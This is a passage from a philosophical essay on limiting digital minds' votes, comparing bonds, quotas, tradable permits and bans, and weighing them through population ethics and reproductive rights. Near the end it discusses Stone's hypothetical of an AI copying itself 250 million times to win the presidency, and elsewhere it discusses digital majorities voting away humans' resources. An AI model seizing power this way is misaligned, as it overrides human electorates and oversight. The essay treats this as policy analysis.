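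Sponsors could lower the cost further by making minds that need very little. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that somebody press a particular red button at least once. A party could build voters that cared only about the button and the election. It could also run its copies slowly, since a copy running at a hundredth of human speed would need roughly a hundredth of the hardware and still have a full vote. The authority could respond by charging a fixed sum for every new mind, whatever its needs, but this would be a tax on creation, and the sponsor could no longer treat it as simply the cost of supporting the minds it makes.

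Even a large bond wouldn't deter a firm whose digital workers are profitable. Suppose the firm borrows 25,000 dollars at 4 per cent to pay the bond for a copied worker. It owes 1,000 dollars a year in interest, but the bond's returns cover the worker's running costs of 1,000 dollars a year, which the firm would otherwise have paid itself. The bond therefore adds nothing to the firm's expenses, provided it can borrow at the rate the bond earns. The firm will keep copying as long as each new worker produces more than it costs. As Shulman and Bostrom note, this copying could push wages down towards the cost of running a mind, which may be less than a human needs to live on.

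A bond is therefore a good way to protect new minds from destitution and taxpayers from the cost of supporting them. It is a poor way to protect elections, because it makes creating voters expensive only if they have no other use. A firm that made five million copies of its most productive worker would pay for them out of the copies' earnings, and all the copies would still vote.

### Quotas

A quota limits the number directly. To see how large it could be, let *H* be the number of human voters and *D* the number of enfranchised digital minds, so that humans make up *H*/(*H* + *D*) of the electorate. If a country wants this share to be at least *s*, it needs *H* ≥ *s*(*H* + *D*). Subtracting *sH* from both sides and dividing by *s* gives the ceiling:

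*D* ≤ *H*(1 − *s*)/*s*

With 200 million human voters and *s* at one half, the ceiling is 200 million digital minds, or one fewer if humans must have a strict majority. With *s* at two thirds, it is 100 million. Two thirds is a natural choice where changing the constitution takes a two-thirds majority, because humans voting together could still change it and digital minds alone could not.

But humans don't vote as a bloc. In an election that splits them 51 to 49, just over 4 million copies can reverse the result, and any of these quotas leaves room for that many:

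| Minimum human share | Most digital minds allowed | Blocs of 4 million that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 200 million | 50 |
| 2/3 | 100 million | 25 |
| 9/10 | 22 million | 5 |
| 98/100 | 4.1 million | 1 |

Limiting how many minds each sponsor can create makes more sense than setting a national quota small enough to rule out even one such bloc. A quota that small would have to keep humans above 98 per cent of the electorate, which would exclude nearly every digital mind in order to stop a few sponsors. With a national quota of 100 million and a ceiling of 200,000 per sponsor, filling the quota would take at least 500 sponsors, and none could reverse a margin wider than a tenth of a percentage point on its own. To overturn a 4-million-vote lead, at least 21 of them would have to create minds that all voted the same way.

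Some elections are much closer than that. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. No workable ceiling could protect a result like this, but almost anything, including the weather, can tip an election that close.

Geography is a more serious problem, because a digital mind can live wherever there is a computer. If 200 million human voters are spread evenly over 435 districts, the number in the US House of Representatives, each district has about 460,000. A sponsor with 200,000 minds could house them all in one district and control 30 per cent of the votes there. Or it could put 20,000 in each of ten districts and flip every one where its side was behind by less than that. The ceiling would have to apply within each district as well as nationally, or the law would have to assign digital minds to districts at random.

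Sponsors would also try to get more than one ceiling. A company could set up a hundred subsidiaries and claim a ceiling for each, so the authority would need to know who really owned them. Digital minds are a harder problem because they can be sponsors too. If each of a firm's 200,000 copies could make 200,000 more, the second generation would number 40 billion. The overall quota would stop them long before that, but by then one firm's copies and their descendants could have filled it. A sponsor's ceiling therefore has to count the minds it creates and all their descendants.

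Independent sponsors might also buy the same product. Suppose five hundred firms each license 200,000 copies of the best accountant on the market. No firm has exceeded its ceiling, but copies of one mind fill all 100 million places in the quota. This could happen without any political motive. So there should also be a ceiling on the number of copies of each original, to limit the damage from any one set of opinions, whoever pays for the copies.

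A quota can limit either the number of minds created in a year or the number existing at one time, and each has a drawback. With a limit of 5 million a year, if no digital mind ever dies, the total reaches 100 million in 20 years and keeps rising. With a limit on the total, once the places are full, a sponsor can make a new mind only when an old one ceases to exist. Shulman and Bostrom already expect economic pressure to make firms delete outdated minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. A full quota would add to that pressure, since a sponsor could also free a place by deleting a copy that had changed its vote.

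The ceiling also moves with the human population. If humans must keep a two-thirds share and the number of human voters falls from 200 million to 180 million, the ceiling drops from 100 million digital minds to 90 million. A country that had filled its quota would then have 10 million too many. It would have to kill or expel some of them to lower their number, and taking away their votes would be a weight limit rather than a limit on creation. The sensible course is to stop issuing permits and accept a human share below two thirds for a while, or to leave some places empty from the beginning.

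### Permits that people can sell

A country with a quota has to decide who gets the permits. In 1964, the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in licences to have children, to hold the human population steady. Every young woman would receive certificates for about 2.2 children, in units of a tenth of a child, which she could buy, sell or give away. The total number of births would stay fixed, but people who badly wanted a large family could have one by buying units from those who didn't.

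The same market could cover digital minds. If a quota of 100 million were divided equally among 200 million human voters, each would get half a permit. Someone who wanted one digital companion would have to buy another half, and people with no interest in digital minds could sell theirs. Unlike a government auction, this would give the proceeds to the people whose votes the new minds dilute.

The obvious objection to Boulding's market is that the rich would buy up the licences. Boulding replied that the market would make incomes more equal, because the rich would spend their money on licences and then on the children, while the poor would be paid for not having any. Many people still find it repugnant that a poor woman might have to sell her chance of having a child to pay the rent.

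The objection is stronger for digital voters than it was against Boulding's proposal, because buyers would gain political power rather than children. To create 4 million copies, a sponsor would need the half-permits of 8 million people, which would cost 800 million dollars if they sold for 100 dollars each. Each seller would keep her own vote, so she might not see what she had given up. But the effect on the election would be the same as if the sponsor had bought the votes of 4 million people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Most democracies make buying votes a crime, even when the seller is happy with the price.

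A cap on how many permits a sponsor can hold would remove most of this danger and keep most of the benefits of trade. A family could still buy a permit or two, and a firm could buy a few thousand. The cap wouldn't make the market fair to people who couldn't afford even one permit. A country could reserve some permits for a lottery. It could also forbid sales altogether, but then unwanted permits would go to waste.

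### Prohibitions

A prohibition bans the creation of a whole class of minds, permanently or for a fixed time. The best-known proposal, in Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021), is a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could be extremely numerous, and some could suffer. We can't calculate the risk because we have no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to computers. The ban would allow time for research, and it might end early or continue past 2050 depending on the results.

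Birch thinks the proposal deserves discussion, and compares it to a chance to go back to the 1950s and stop the intensive farming of fast-growing chickens before it began. But he thinks it probably goes further than necessary. He also sees a problem with the word "knowingly". Most AI researchers don't believe they risk creating a conscious system, so the ban wouldn't apply to them, even if they were being reckless, as a drunk driver can be while believing he is driving safely. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) makes the stronger objection that the proposal as it stands rests on a category error.

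For the voting problem, it matters more that Metzinger wants the ban in order to prevent suffering. He lists conditions that a system must meet to suffer, among them consciousness and a conscious model of itself, and says that blocking any one of them would prevent suffering. If engineers learned to do this by removing only the capacity for negative experience, his case for the ban would largely disappear, and a sponsor could make a billion minds that could not suffer but held firm political opinions. Metzinger also worries that digital minds will have too little political representation rather than too much, and begins by complaining that no country's political process represents the conscious machines of the future.

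Part of his argument, that one shouldn't run large, irreversible risks in ignorance, applies to constitutions as well as to suffering. Manufacturing voters in large numbers could be hard to reverse, because the new majority would have to agree to reverse it. But the ignorance is of a different kind, since it is clear even without a theory of consciousness that 4 million copies of a party chairman would swing an election. We lack institutions that could cope with them, and a legislature could work on those without waiting for neuroscience.

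A second argument for restraint concerns AI systems that may or may not be persons. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that if we give them full rights, we risk sacrificing real human interests for the sake of objects, and if we don't, we risk treating persons as slaves or second-class citizens. He and Garza recommend avoiding this dilemma by not creating AIs when it is unclear whether they would deserve humanlike moral consideration, a rule they call the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle.

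Schwitzgebel writes that equal rights for AI systems presumably include the right to vote, and that the political consequences could be radical if the systems were numerous. In *Debatable AI Persons*, he considers a group of systems that are 15 per cent likely to be persons. Treating them as full equals would mean rescuing two of them over one human in an emergency and giving them a path to citizenship and the vote.

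One compromise would give such systems rights in proportion to the probability that they are persons. For voting, this would be another limit on the weight of their votes. A hundred million systems, each with a 15 per cent chance of being a person, would have 15 million votes between them. If they turned out not to be persons, machines with no stake in the result would have received 15 million votes, enough to decide a close election. If they were persons, they would be 85 million votes short. Schwitzgebel rejects proportional rights in general because real persons would still get much less than they deserve.

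Uncertainty about a mind's status gives a voting-related reason not to create it. That reason does not apply to minds whose status is clear, such as faithful emulations of human adults and their copies, so a policy based on it would keep out the doubtful systems but still let a political party copy its chairman.

Another potentially serious drawback, which Schwitzgebel concedes, is that the policy might forbid some of the most advanced AI projects if the science of consciousness stays unsettled. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) objects that, given the economic forces behind AI, nobody can guarantee that systems of uncertain status won't arise anyway, and that the useful question is how to treat them once they exist. The prediction seems right, but it isn't a reason to make more of these systems than necessary. A country that expected total prevention to fail could still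 try to keep the number small.

A sponsor would look for ways around any ban. If the law forbids research aimed at consciousness, the sponsor will say it is aiming at better customer service. If the law forbids copying, the sponsor can make minds that differ slightly from the original. The safest wording would ban the result, a new mind that has or could claim a vote, whatever the sponsor's purpose or method.

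### A ban that ends with the count

A temporary ban on copying digital minds only postpones the problem for elections, because copying can resume the day the ban expires. The delay achieves very little unless the legislature uses it to write permanent rules.

A temporary ban works much better for a single count of preferences that sets an AI's goals. It needs to last only until the count is over, because any minds a sponsor creates after that can't change the result. Many people who would never accept a permanent limit on creating minds might agree to wait a year or two.

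Small breaches would also matter less. In a plain average over eight billion humans, somebody would need about 81 million secret copies to get 1 per cent of the total weight. Starting with one mind and doubling every week, that would take 27 weeks and a conspicuous amount of hardware. The ban would have to take effect before the public learned of it, because people would rush to make copies if it were announced in advance. Stored minds would have to count as created, or sponsors would prepare copies ahead of time and start them when they were needed.

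Unlike a cut-off date, a ban of this kind would leave no existing mind out of the count if everyone obeyed it. But a digital mind created a week after the count, or a human child born that week, would have no share in setting the AI's goals. The designers would have to protect both in some other way, for example by having the AI give weight to the interests of whoever came to exist later. They would also need a firm date for the count, because people who were happy with the existing population might otherwise keep finding reasons to postpone it, making a short ban permanent.

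### Who would pay for a quota

Unlike a single count, elections would need lasting limits on the creation of digital minds, and most of the burden would fall on people who had never thought of creating voters. Shiller, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to estimate what digital minds will be used for. In his median forecast, most are consumer products, such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. In the average across all his scenarios, which is dominated by a few unlikely futures with enormous numbers of digital minds, the largest groups are participants in simulations and replacements for white-collar workers. Robots are a small part of the total in both the median and the average.

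He also doubts that computing power will limit the number of digital minds. Chips will probably be plentiful enough for most of what people want, so the limit will be demand, which depends on how comfortable people are with machines that resemble persons. If he is right, a quota would be the main thing preventing many people from having a digital mind they wanted.

The shortage could be severe. If each of 200 million human voters wanted one digital companion, the two-thirds quota would allow companions for only half of them, even if employers got no digital minds. Employers would want a great many, and Shiller points out that while the number of social companions is likely to depend on the number of humans, other uses may have no such limit. In an open market for permits, a bank that needed analysts would outbid a lonely pensioner, and a political party that expected a close election might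 outbid them both.

A legislature couldn't solve this by exempting sponsors with no political aims, because a firm that copies its best worker shifts elections whether it means to or not. It could instead try to steer demand toward minds that have no claim to vote. Many digital minds in Shiller's looser sense may have no interests and so no such claim, and a quota on enfranchised minds wouldn't apply to them. Companies would then have a good reason to make companions and assistants that clearly weren't persons, as the Excluded Middle policy also recommends, and many customers might never notice the difference.

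Other people would need to create a real mind to get what they want. A dying woman who wanted to continue as an emulation would need a place in the quota, although her vote would only replace the one she had as a human. The law could exempt her by allowing one emulation for each human voter who dies, since this wouldn't enlarge the electorate. An emulation who wanted a child would be much harder to exempt, because the child would be an additional voter even if its parent cared little about politics.

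## Whether a being that is never created is wronged

An emulation who wants a child can object to a quota that stops her. The child can't, because it doesn't exist. This difference is the basis of the main argument for limiting creation instead of voting weight. Nobody seems to have set the argument out in full for digital minds, but its parts come from a long debate about having children:

1. A mind with a reduced vote exists and has a claim to an equal say. The law that reduces its vote wrongs it.
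2. A mind that nobody ever makes doesn't exist at any time, so no law can wrong it.
3. If two laws protect elections equally well and are otherwise alike, a legislature should choose the one that wrongs fewer beings.
4. So it should limit creation and give a full vote to every mind it admits.

The condition "otherwise alike" leaves out many considerations, including the complaints of people who want to create minds. The argument also doesn't apply to would-be migrants, who already exist and can object to being excluded.

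*Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson, 1967) is a classic defence of the second step. Critics had said that utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on happiness, would oblige people to have as many happy children as they could. Narveson replied that every duty exists for somebody's sake. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, they have let nobody down. He compared this to promising, since we ought to keep our promises but needn't make as many as possible in order to keep them. He later summed up his point as a commitment not "to making happy people, but only to making people happy". Philosophers call this view person-affecting, because it holds that a choice is bad only if it is bad for some particular person.

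Narveson also put the point in terms of logic, and his version fits voting well. A country can meet a duty to give every adult mind under the law a full vote either by giving one to each such mind it has or by having no such minds. It breaks the duty only if some actual mind has less than a full vote. A country with no digital minds therefore complies, while one with 200 million digital minds that each have half a vote breaks the duty 200 million times.

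By the same logic, Narveson thought it wrong to have a child who would certainly be miserable, because that child would exist and suffer. He also suggested that the public may prohibit births that would burden it, though he didn't defend this at length. A limit on creating digital minds to protect elections would rest on a similar idea.

An unrestricted aim of wronging fewer beings would rule out having children, because nearly everyone suffers some injustice in life. Rendall (2011) makes a similar point about poverty in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, that the most reliable way to minimise the number of people with poor lives would be to have no children. So the argument should count only the wrongs that the voting rule itself does. A quota with full votes does no such wrong to the minds it admits, and a total ban does none either, so the argument gives no reason to prefer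 a ban to a quota.

### Minds that would not have existed on other terms

Suppose voters would never accept another 100 million digital minds with full votes, but would accept them with half a vote each. A mind created under this rule has a good life and could not have had a full vote, because it would otherwise never have existed. It is hard to see how the rule has made that mind worse off.

This is a version of the problem Parfit (1984) made famous in *The Non-Identity Problem*. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a baby and, because she is so young, gives the child a bad start in life. Most people think she should have waited. But if she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg, and the child she has is glad to be alive. Her choice wasn't worse for that child, so it is hard to say what was wrong with it.

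Parfit found the same puzzle in public policy. If a community adopts a policy of using up its resources, people a few centuries later will have a much lower quality of life. But the policy also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a century or two nobody alive would have existed without it. The policy is therefore not worse for any of them, yet Parfit thought the objection to it was just as strong as if it were.

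Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* gives a more disturbing case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* retells it, a couple accept 50,000 dollars to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused the contract and had a child anyway, it would almost certainly have been a different child, so the contract isn't worse for the slave child. If a choice can be wrong only when it is worse for someone, then the couple did nothing wrong, which hardly anyone can believe.

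The non-identity problem applies less neatly to digital minds than to children. A child's identity depends on which sperm meets which egg, so a small delay in conception produces a different child. A digital mind starts from a file, so often the same mind would exist whether a sponsor ran it this week or next year, under one voting law or another.

Compare a quota that admits 100 million minds with full votes and a weight limit that admits 200 million with half a vote each. Digital minds have 100 million votes in total under both. If sponsors would make the same first 100 million minds in either case, the weight limit costs each of those minds half a vote, and they can complain in the ordinary way. Only the other 100 million owe their existence to it. (For exact copies, it may be hard to say whether the first one made under one law is the same individual as the first one made under the other.)

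Besides, a mind's existence depends on the law only until somebody creates it. After that, the legislature can raise the mind's voting weight to 1 and the mind will still exist. In Kavka's case, the puzzle excuses at most the couple. The rich man could free his slave at any time, and he makes the slave worse off by not doing so. Likewise, a legislature that keeps an existing mind's vote at one half makes that mind worse off at every election.

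The legislature might answer that voters admitted these minds only on condition that the terms would last. That is a real difficulty, since voters who expected the next parliament to grant full votes might have refused to admit any of them. But the minds never agreed to the condition. Shulman and Bostrom recognise the general problem that a compromise can look attractive before digital minds exist and still be wrong to enforce once they do.

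### Whether half a vote is enough like slavery

The remaining question is whether the decision to create the extra minds on such terms wrongs them. Many philosophers respond to Kavka's case by arguing that one can wrong people without making them worse off. James Woodward gives the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent still wrongs him. Bradley and Saad also accept that one can wrong people without harming them, as when someone takes undue risks with another person who escapes unhurt. On this view, the couple violate the child's right not to be a slave, even though he gains from existing.

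Whether the reply applies to a mind with half a vote depends on why the couple's act is wrong. According to Rendall, Kavka gave two explanations. One is that the slave's life falls below a minimum that everyone's life should reach. This hardly applies to a mind with half a vote, which could have friends, property, interesting work and access to the courts, and might have a better life than most humans. Bradley and Saad's Emma, who has no vote and can't own anything or make a contract, is much closer to Kavka's slave.

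Kavka's other explanation is that the couple use their power over the child's existence to impose unfair terms on the child. Rendall compares them to a doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation. The patient gains more than the doctor does, but the doctor still exploits her. This explanation can apply to people whose lives are good. Kavka also imagined a pill that makes sex more pleasurable but causes a mild birth defect, such as a missing thumb. The child has a good life and would not have existed if the parent hadn't paused to take the pill, but the parent has still put a small pleasure ahead of the child's health. A digital mind with half a vote is in a position more like this child's than like a slave's.

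Rendall also discusses two women from Parfit's work who would each have a child with a handicap if they conceived now. Paula could avoid this by waiting, while Petra's child would have the handicap whenever she conceived. If the handicap is mild, it seems wrong for Paula to go ahead but not for Petra. A legislature is like Paula if its quota has room for minds with full votes, but it prefers to create minds with half a vote so that existing voters keep more power. It is like Petra if the only minds it can safely create are ones with half a vote.

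Few legislatures will be quite like Petra, because legislatures write the rules that limit their own options. But a legislature that halves digital minds' votes to stop sponsors from swamping elections has a much better reason than the greed of the slave child's parents, who make 50,000 dollars. Halving the votes only lets existing voters keep the influence they already had.

The airline case points to a further objection. Woodward holds that racial discrimination is wrong because it is unfair and stigmatises people, regardless of how it affects their other interests. A law that gave new minds half a vote and everyone else a full one would stigmatise the new minds. Vote-splitting is a little better in this respect because it doesn't rank a copy below its original, although it ranks both below their neighbours.

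Parfit doubted that rights could solve the problem, because people might waive them. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man whose mother had been 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times*. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If told that his mother had violated his right to a good start, he could have waived that right. Many minds with half a vote might feel the same. But Parfit conceded, in the case of the depleted resources, that we can't assume everyone would waive their rights, so rights may still provide some objection.

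Rendall adds that some rights shouldn't be waivable. When a stronger party can choose which individuals will benefit, each individual may gain by accepting bad terms while the group gets less than its fair share. Laws often prohibit waiving rights in such cases, much as they already prohibit selling votes.

So the reply applies here too, but the wrong is much smaller than in Kavka's case, and most of the blame belongs to the legislature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an enslaved couple whose children will certainly be slaves too. It seems harsh to say that the couple act wrongly by having a child. Likewise, a digital mind that copies itself in a country that halves votes doesn't seem to wrong its copy, though the people who keep the law in force may.

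The argument for creation limits therefore needs a more careful view than the simplest person-affecting one. If a choice wrongs people only by making them worse off, a mind that never exists has no complaint, but neither does a mind that exists only because the law limited it to half a vote. The argument has to hold that we can wrong only beings who exist at some time, but can wrong them without making them worse off. This position is coherent, and it explains why the couple wrong the slave child.

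Shulman and Bostrom object to strict person-affecting views because such views would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for the consultancy Arb Research, replies that this objection doesn't settle whether creating happy people is good. One can think that creating a happy person is neutral and still think a choice can be bad when it is worse for nobody.

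### The value of the lives given up

Other philosophers think a good life is worth creating even though nobody would miss it if it were never created. Narveson quotes J. J. C. Smart, who compared a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million equally happy beings and couldn't help preferring the larger. Narveson thought this was a matter of taste. Parfit (2017) rejected Narveson's approach because, if an act that is worse for no one can't be wrong, we would do nothing wrong if we all chose to have no children and human history ended, despite everything our successors might have achieved over the next billion years.

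The total view, which goes furthest, holds that we should make the total well-being of everyone who ever lives as large as possible. On this view, digital minds matter enormously, because many of them could be what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Some of the advantage would come from needing less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, as in one of their examples, it would support 120 times as much life.

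Digital lives could also be happier. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves that chance nearly as much. A designer could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains and leave out the boredom that makes human pleasures fade.

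To see what this means for voting, suppose a weight limit would lead to 10 billion digital minds and a quota would allow 100 million. Let a life with a full vote be worth *v*, and let a reduced vote lower its value by *d*. Leaving aside effects on humans, the total view favours the weight limit if

10 billion × (*v* − *d*) > 100 million × *v*

which simplifies to *d* < 0.99*v*. The loss of an equal vote would have to destroy 99 per cent of a life's value before the quota came out ahead. Even people who care passionately about the vote don't think that.

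But a quota might give up much less well-being than this calculation suggests, because it limits the number of voters, not their total well-being. A hundred million minds running at a thousand times human speed would have 100 billion years of experience each calendar year, but might still have only one vote each. Since hardware needs rise roughly in line with speed, at least up to a point, this needn't require more hardware than getting the same total experience from a larger number of slower minds.

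How much well-being a quota would prevent also depends on what size of mind produces it most efficiently. Shulman and Bostrom consider it somewhat unlikely that minds of about human size would be the most efficient. If giant minds are more efficient, sponsors could create a great deal of well-being within a quota. If tiny, insect-like minds are more efficient, they would presumably have no vote and so fall outside the quota. So a quota would prevent an extremely large amount of well-being mainly if the most efficient minds were close to human size and running them faster was a poor substitute for making more. Someone who values a variety of individual lives might well think running them faster was a poor substitute.

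A quota also doesn't have to be permanent. Bostrom and Shulman note that on total views, a good life counts equally whether it comes now or in a distant galaxy in the far future. On such a view, a strict quota for a century would lose little value if it made a large and flourishing digital population more likely afterwards, but a permanent quota would be much harder to justify.

Many philosophers reject the total view because it would require too much of existing people. Pummer writes in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that it would require us to let everyone now alive bear enormous burdens so that the far future contained 10⁴⁰ happy people instead of 10²⁰. He denies that we must ever create people just because they would be happy, but accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction.

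Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries would get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans would get 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest it might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

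The forum post for Arb Research points out that the 90 per cent figure is unexplained. Presumably the idea is that extra wealth does less and less for people who already have plenty, but it would have to do very little for the figure to be right. Suppose every tenfold increase in resources improves human lives by the same amount. A share of 0.01 per cent is four tenfold steps below having everything. For humans to get 90 per cent of the possible improvement over today, those four steps must be a tenth of the total, so the economy must grow by 40 tenfold steps, or 10⁴⁰-fold. If it grew a millionfold, humans would get only a third of the possible improvement. They would still have a hundred times today's resources, so the compromise could be a very good deal for them even if the 90 per cent is wrong.

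The compromise covers the division of resources but not votes. If digital minds had full votes and greatly outnumbered humans, they could vote to take the last 0.01 per cent. A quota would prevent this, and might still allow most of the well-being if the admitted minds were large or fast. Limiting the weight of their votes would also prevent it, but the minds with almost all the wealth would then have less than an equal say, and they probably would not accept this for long.

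### Minds designed to be content

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a supermajority of happy digital minds could protect the compromise if their makers gave them a wish to preserve it. A sponsor could similarly design minds to be content with half a vote. Such minds wouldn't complain, so it might seem that nobody had wronged them.

Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why this may be less objectionable than engineering a child's desires. A child might have some natural character that the engineering would override, but a digital mind has no obvious default. Its programmers have to give it some motives, so they may as well choose ones with good results. An engineered child might also have hidden wishes that conflict with the ones its parents chose, a conflict that a digital mind could perhaps avoid. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* defends the more extreme practice of designing intelligent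 robots that want to serve humans without pay. If that is permissible, designing a digital mind that doesn't object to having half a vote should be as well.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, takes the opposite side. He begins with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the state shows flowers to babies of the servant caste and then gives them electric shocks, so that they will grow up to dislike nature and keep the factories busy. He then imagines AI servants who are happy, do nothing immoral and could leave whenever they liked. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because everything they want depends on what somebody else wants, and because they have their desires only since these suit their creators.

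Only the second reason clearly applies to half a vote. A mind could accept a smaller vote and still have many ambitions of its own. But if it accepts the smaller vote because existing voters wanted it to, its makers have shaped its desires for their own benefit. Bales suspects that a created being can still be autonomous if its maker chose its goals for the being's own flourishing and left it substantial freedom to reflect on them.

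A sponsor could get the same result without engineering anything. Suppose an emulated volunteer who has never cared about politics cheerfully gives up half her vote, and the sponsor then makes a million copies of her. Bales borrows an example of two students. Ann is naturally hard-working, and a dean hypnotises Beth into becoming just like Ann. Ann seems autonomous and Beth doesn't, because of how each came to be that way. The volunteer is like Ann, and her copies inherit her character.

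Bostrom and Shulman nevertheless warn against relying on consent in such cases. Employers would want compliant workers, so an unusually compliant individual could copy itself until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. Bostrom and Shulman think makers should design minds that are likely to approve of their own creation, but should not create miserable minds, even ones that would approve, because a mind's approval doesn't prove that its maker treated it well.

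The angry man who wrote to *The Times* could waive his right because his gladness was his own. If his mother had built it into him, his letter would have been much weaker evidence that she had done him no wrong. A sponsor who designs a mind to accept half a vote is in effect consenting on its behalf. The mind's consent would count for much only if the mind could reconsider and get a full vote on request. But then a million copies of a party chairman could ask for full votes just before an election. Requiring ten years' notice would turn the rule into a waiting period, with the problems that waiting periods have. Consent that can't be withdrawn protects elections much better, but it does little to answer the complaint.

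### How the argument fares on each view

Even the total view doesn't imply that a quota wrongs the minds it keeps from existing. On that view, the quota may be wrong because it makes the world worse, but there is still no victim. What changes from one view of population ethics to another is whether the lack of a victim is enough to favour creation limits:

| View | Objection to leaving a happy mind uncreated | Objection to half a vote as the price of existing | Limit favoured, other things equal |
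|---|---|---|---|
| A choice is wrong only if worse for someone | None | None | Quota, if many of the same minds would exist either way |
| A choice can wrong someone without making them worse off | None | Unequal standing | Quota |
| Total | Lost well-being | Any well-being lost with the vote | Usually weight limit |
| Average | Only if the mind would raise the average | Any fall in the average | Depends on how well off digital minds are |
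| Critical level | Only if its life would be good enough | Serious if it makes the life fall short | Weight limit for very good lives |

The average view judges a population by its average well-being. Suppose 200 million humans each have a life worth 1, and a digital mind with a full vote has a life worth 2. With a quota of 100 million digital minds, the average is 1.33. With 10 billion digital minds and reduced votes, the average is higher unless losing an equal vote removes about a third or more of the value of each digital life. If digital minds were worse off than humans, adding billions of them would lower the average, and the quota would give the better result. A well-known objection is that this view forbids creating a very happy child if everyone else is even happier.

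Critical-level views count a new life as an improvement only if it is better than some threshold. If digital minds have lives far above the threshold, the result is much the same as on the total view. But a reduced vote might bring lives that are just above the threshold below it. Every extra mind would then make the world worse, and a quota would be better.

Many people will want to combine these views, giving some weight to new happy lives and more to people who already exist. The philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses a couple whose third child would be very happy but would burden the two they already have. The child's happiness is a reason to have it, and the burden on its siblings is a reason not to. An extra digital voter is much like the third child, since its life may be very good but its vote dilutes everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says defenders of such mixed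 views haven't explained in enough detail how to balance the two kinds of reason. Until they do, a mixed view could support either limit.

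## Reproductive freedom and equal treatment

The case for not creating digital minds doesn't account for the people who want to create them. These people already exist, and a limit on creation may stop them from doing one of the things they care about most. Some would be digital minds themselves, who could have descendants only by copying themselves.

Humans could also have serious reasons to create digital minds. A widow might want her husband back, or a couple might want a digital child. A quota on enfranchised minds could steer many customers towards companions that have no interests, but that wouldn't help the widow, because a version of her husband that didn't mind being owned or switched off wouldn't be much like him. Other people would find a friend inauthentic if it had no wish to run its own life, or would think it wrong to make a mind designed to serve. All these people want minds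 that care about their own freedom, which are the minds most likely to demand a vote.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right "to marry and found a family". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* notes that a right to procreate could be a negative right against coercive interference or a positive right, which would normally mean a claim to help. A digital mind with only the negative right couldn't demand free hardware. But it could object to a creation limit, because the state would be stopping it from making a descendant on hardware it had paid for.

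### Four things a mind might mean by copying

A digital mind that asks to copy itself could want any of four things, only one of which is much like having a child.

| Act | Extra minds running | Main freedom at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Having a descendant | One or more, indefinitely | Reproduction |
| Keeping a backup | None, unless somebody starts it | Survival |
| Moving to new hardware | None, once the old version stops | Survival and movement |
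| Running a temporary worker | One or more, until the job ends | Work |

A backup is a stored file that doesn't experience anything or vote. If the original is lost and somebody runs the backup, the number of voters stays the same. The backup adds a mind only if somebody runs it while the original is still running.

Moving a mind can also involve copying it, because the computer may write the mind to a new machine before erasing it from the old one. Bostrom and Shulman hold that such "teleportation" can satisfy a mind's interest in survival and need not be wrong if the mind consents. A mind could die if the law made it wait for a permit before leaving a failing computer. So a quota should not count moves or dormant backups, and a mind's claim to both is stronger than any claim to reproduce.

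Temporary workers are a harder case. Suppose an emulated accountant runs fifty copies of herself during the tax season and deletes them in May. She makes the copies to get more work done rather than to have a family, and a right to have children has never included a right to staff a firm with them. Deleting the copies might also amount to fifty deaths, unless they can merge their memories back into hers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of one AI might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. The accountant and her copies could share one vote, though that would limit the weight of their votes rather than the number of copies she can make.

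That leaves descendants. An exact copy is an unusual kind of child, since it already has its parent's memories and doesn't need raising. In some ways it is more like a twin created later. A digital mind that wanted to raise a child might prefer to make a new mind that combined its own traits with a partner's and started out knowing very little. If it could reproduce only by copying, as Calo's machine believes of itself, a right to reproduce would have to cover copying, but it is hard to see why the right would cover a million copies.

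### Whether a court would strike down a limit

In *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, the science-fiction writer Eric James Stone supposes that self-aware AIs become legal persons with all the rights of natural-born citizens. He argues that a law limiting their reproduction would then be unconstitutional, because American courts would never accept a law that limited how many children people could have according to their race.

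Stone then imagines a 17-year-old AI that wants to be president and makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, it is 35 and old enough to run, and its copies are 18 and old enough to vote. It wins even if every human votes against it. Stone admits that the case is extreme and that other AIs might copy themselves to oppose the candidate. He uses the example to ask whether the precedents for extending rights should apply to such an unfamiliar kind of person.

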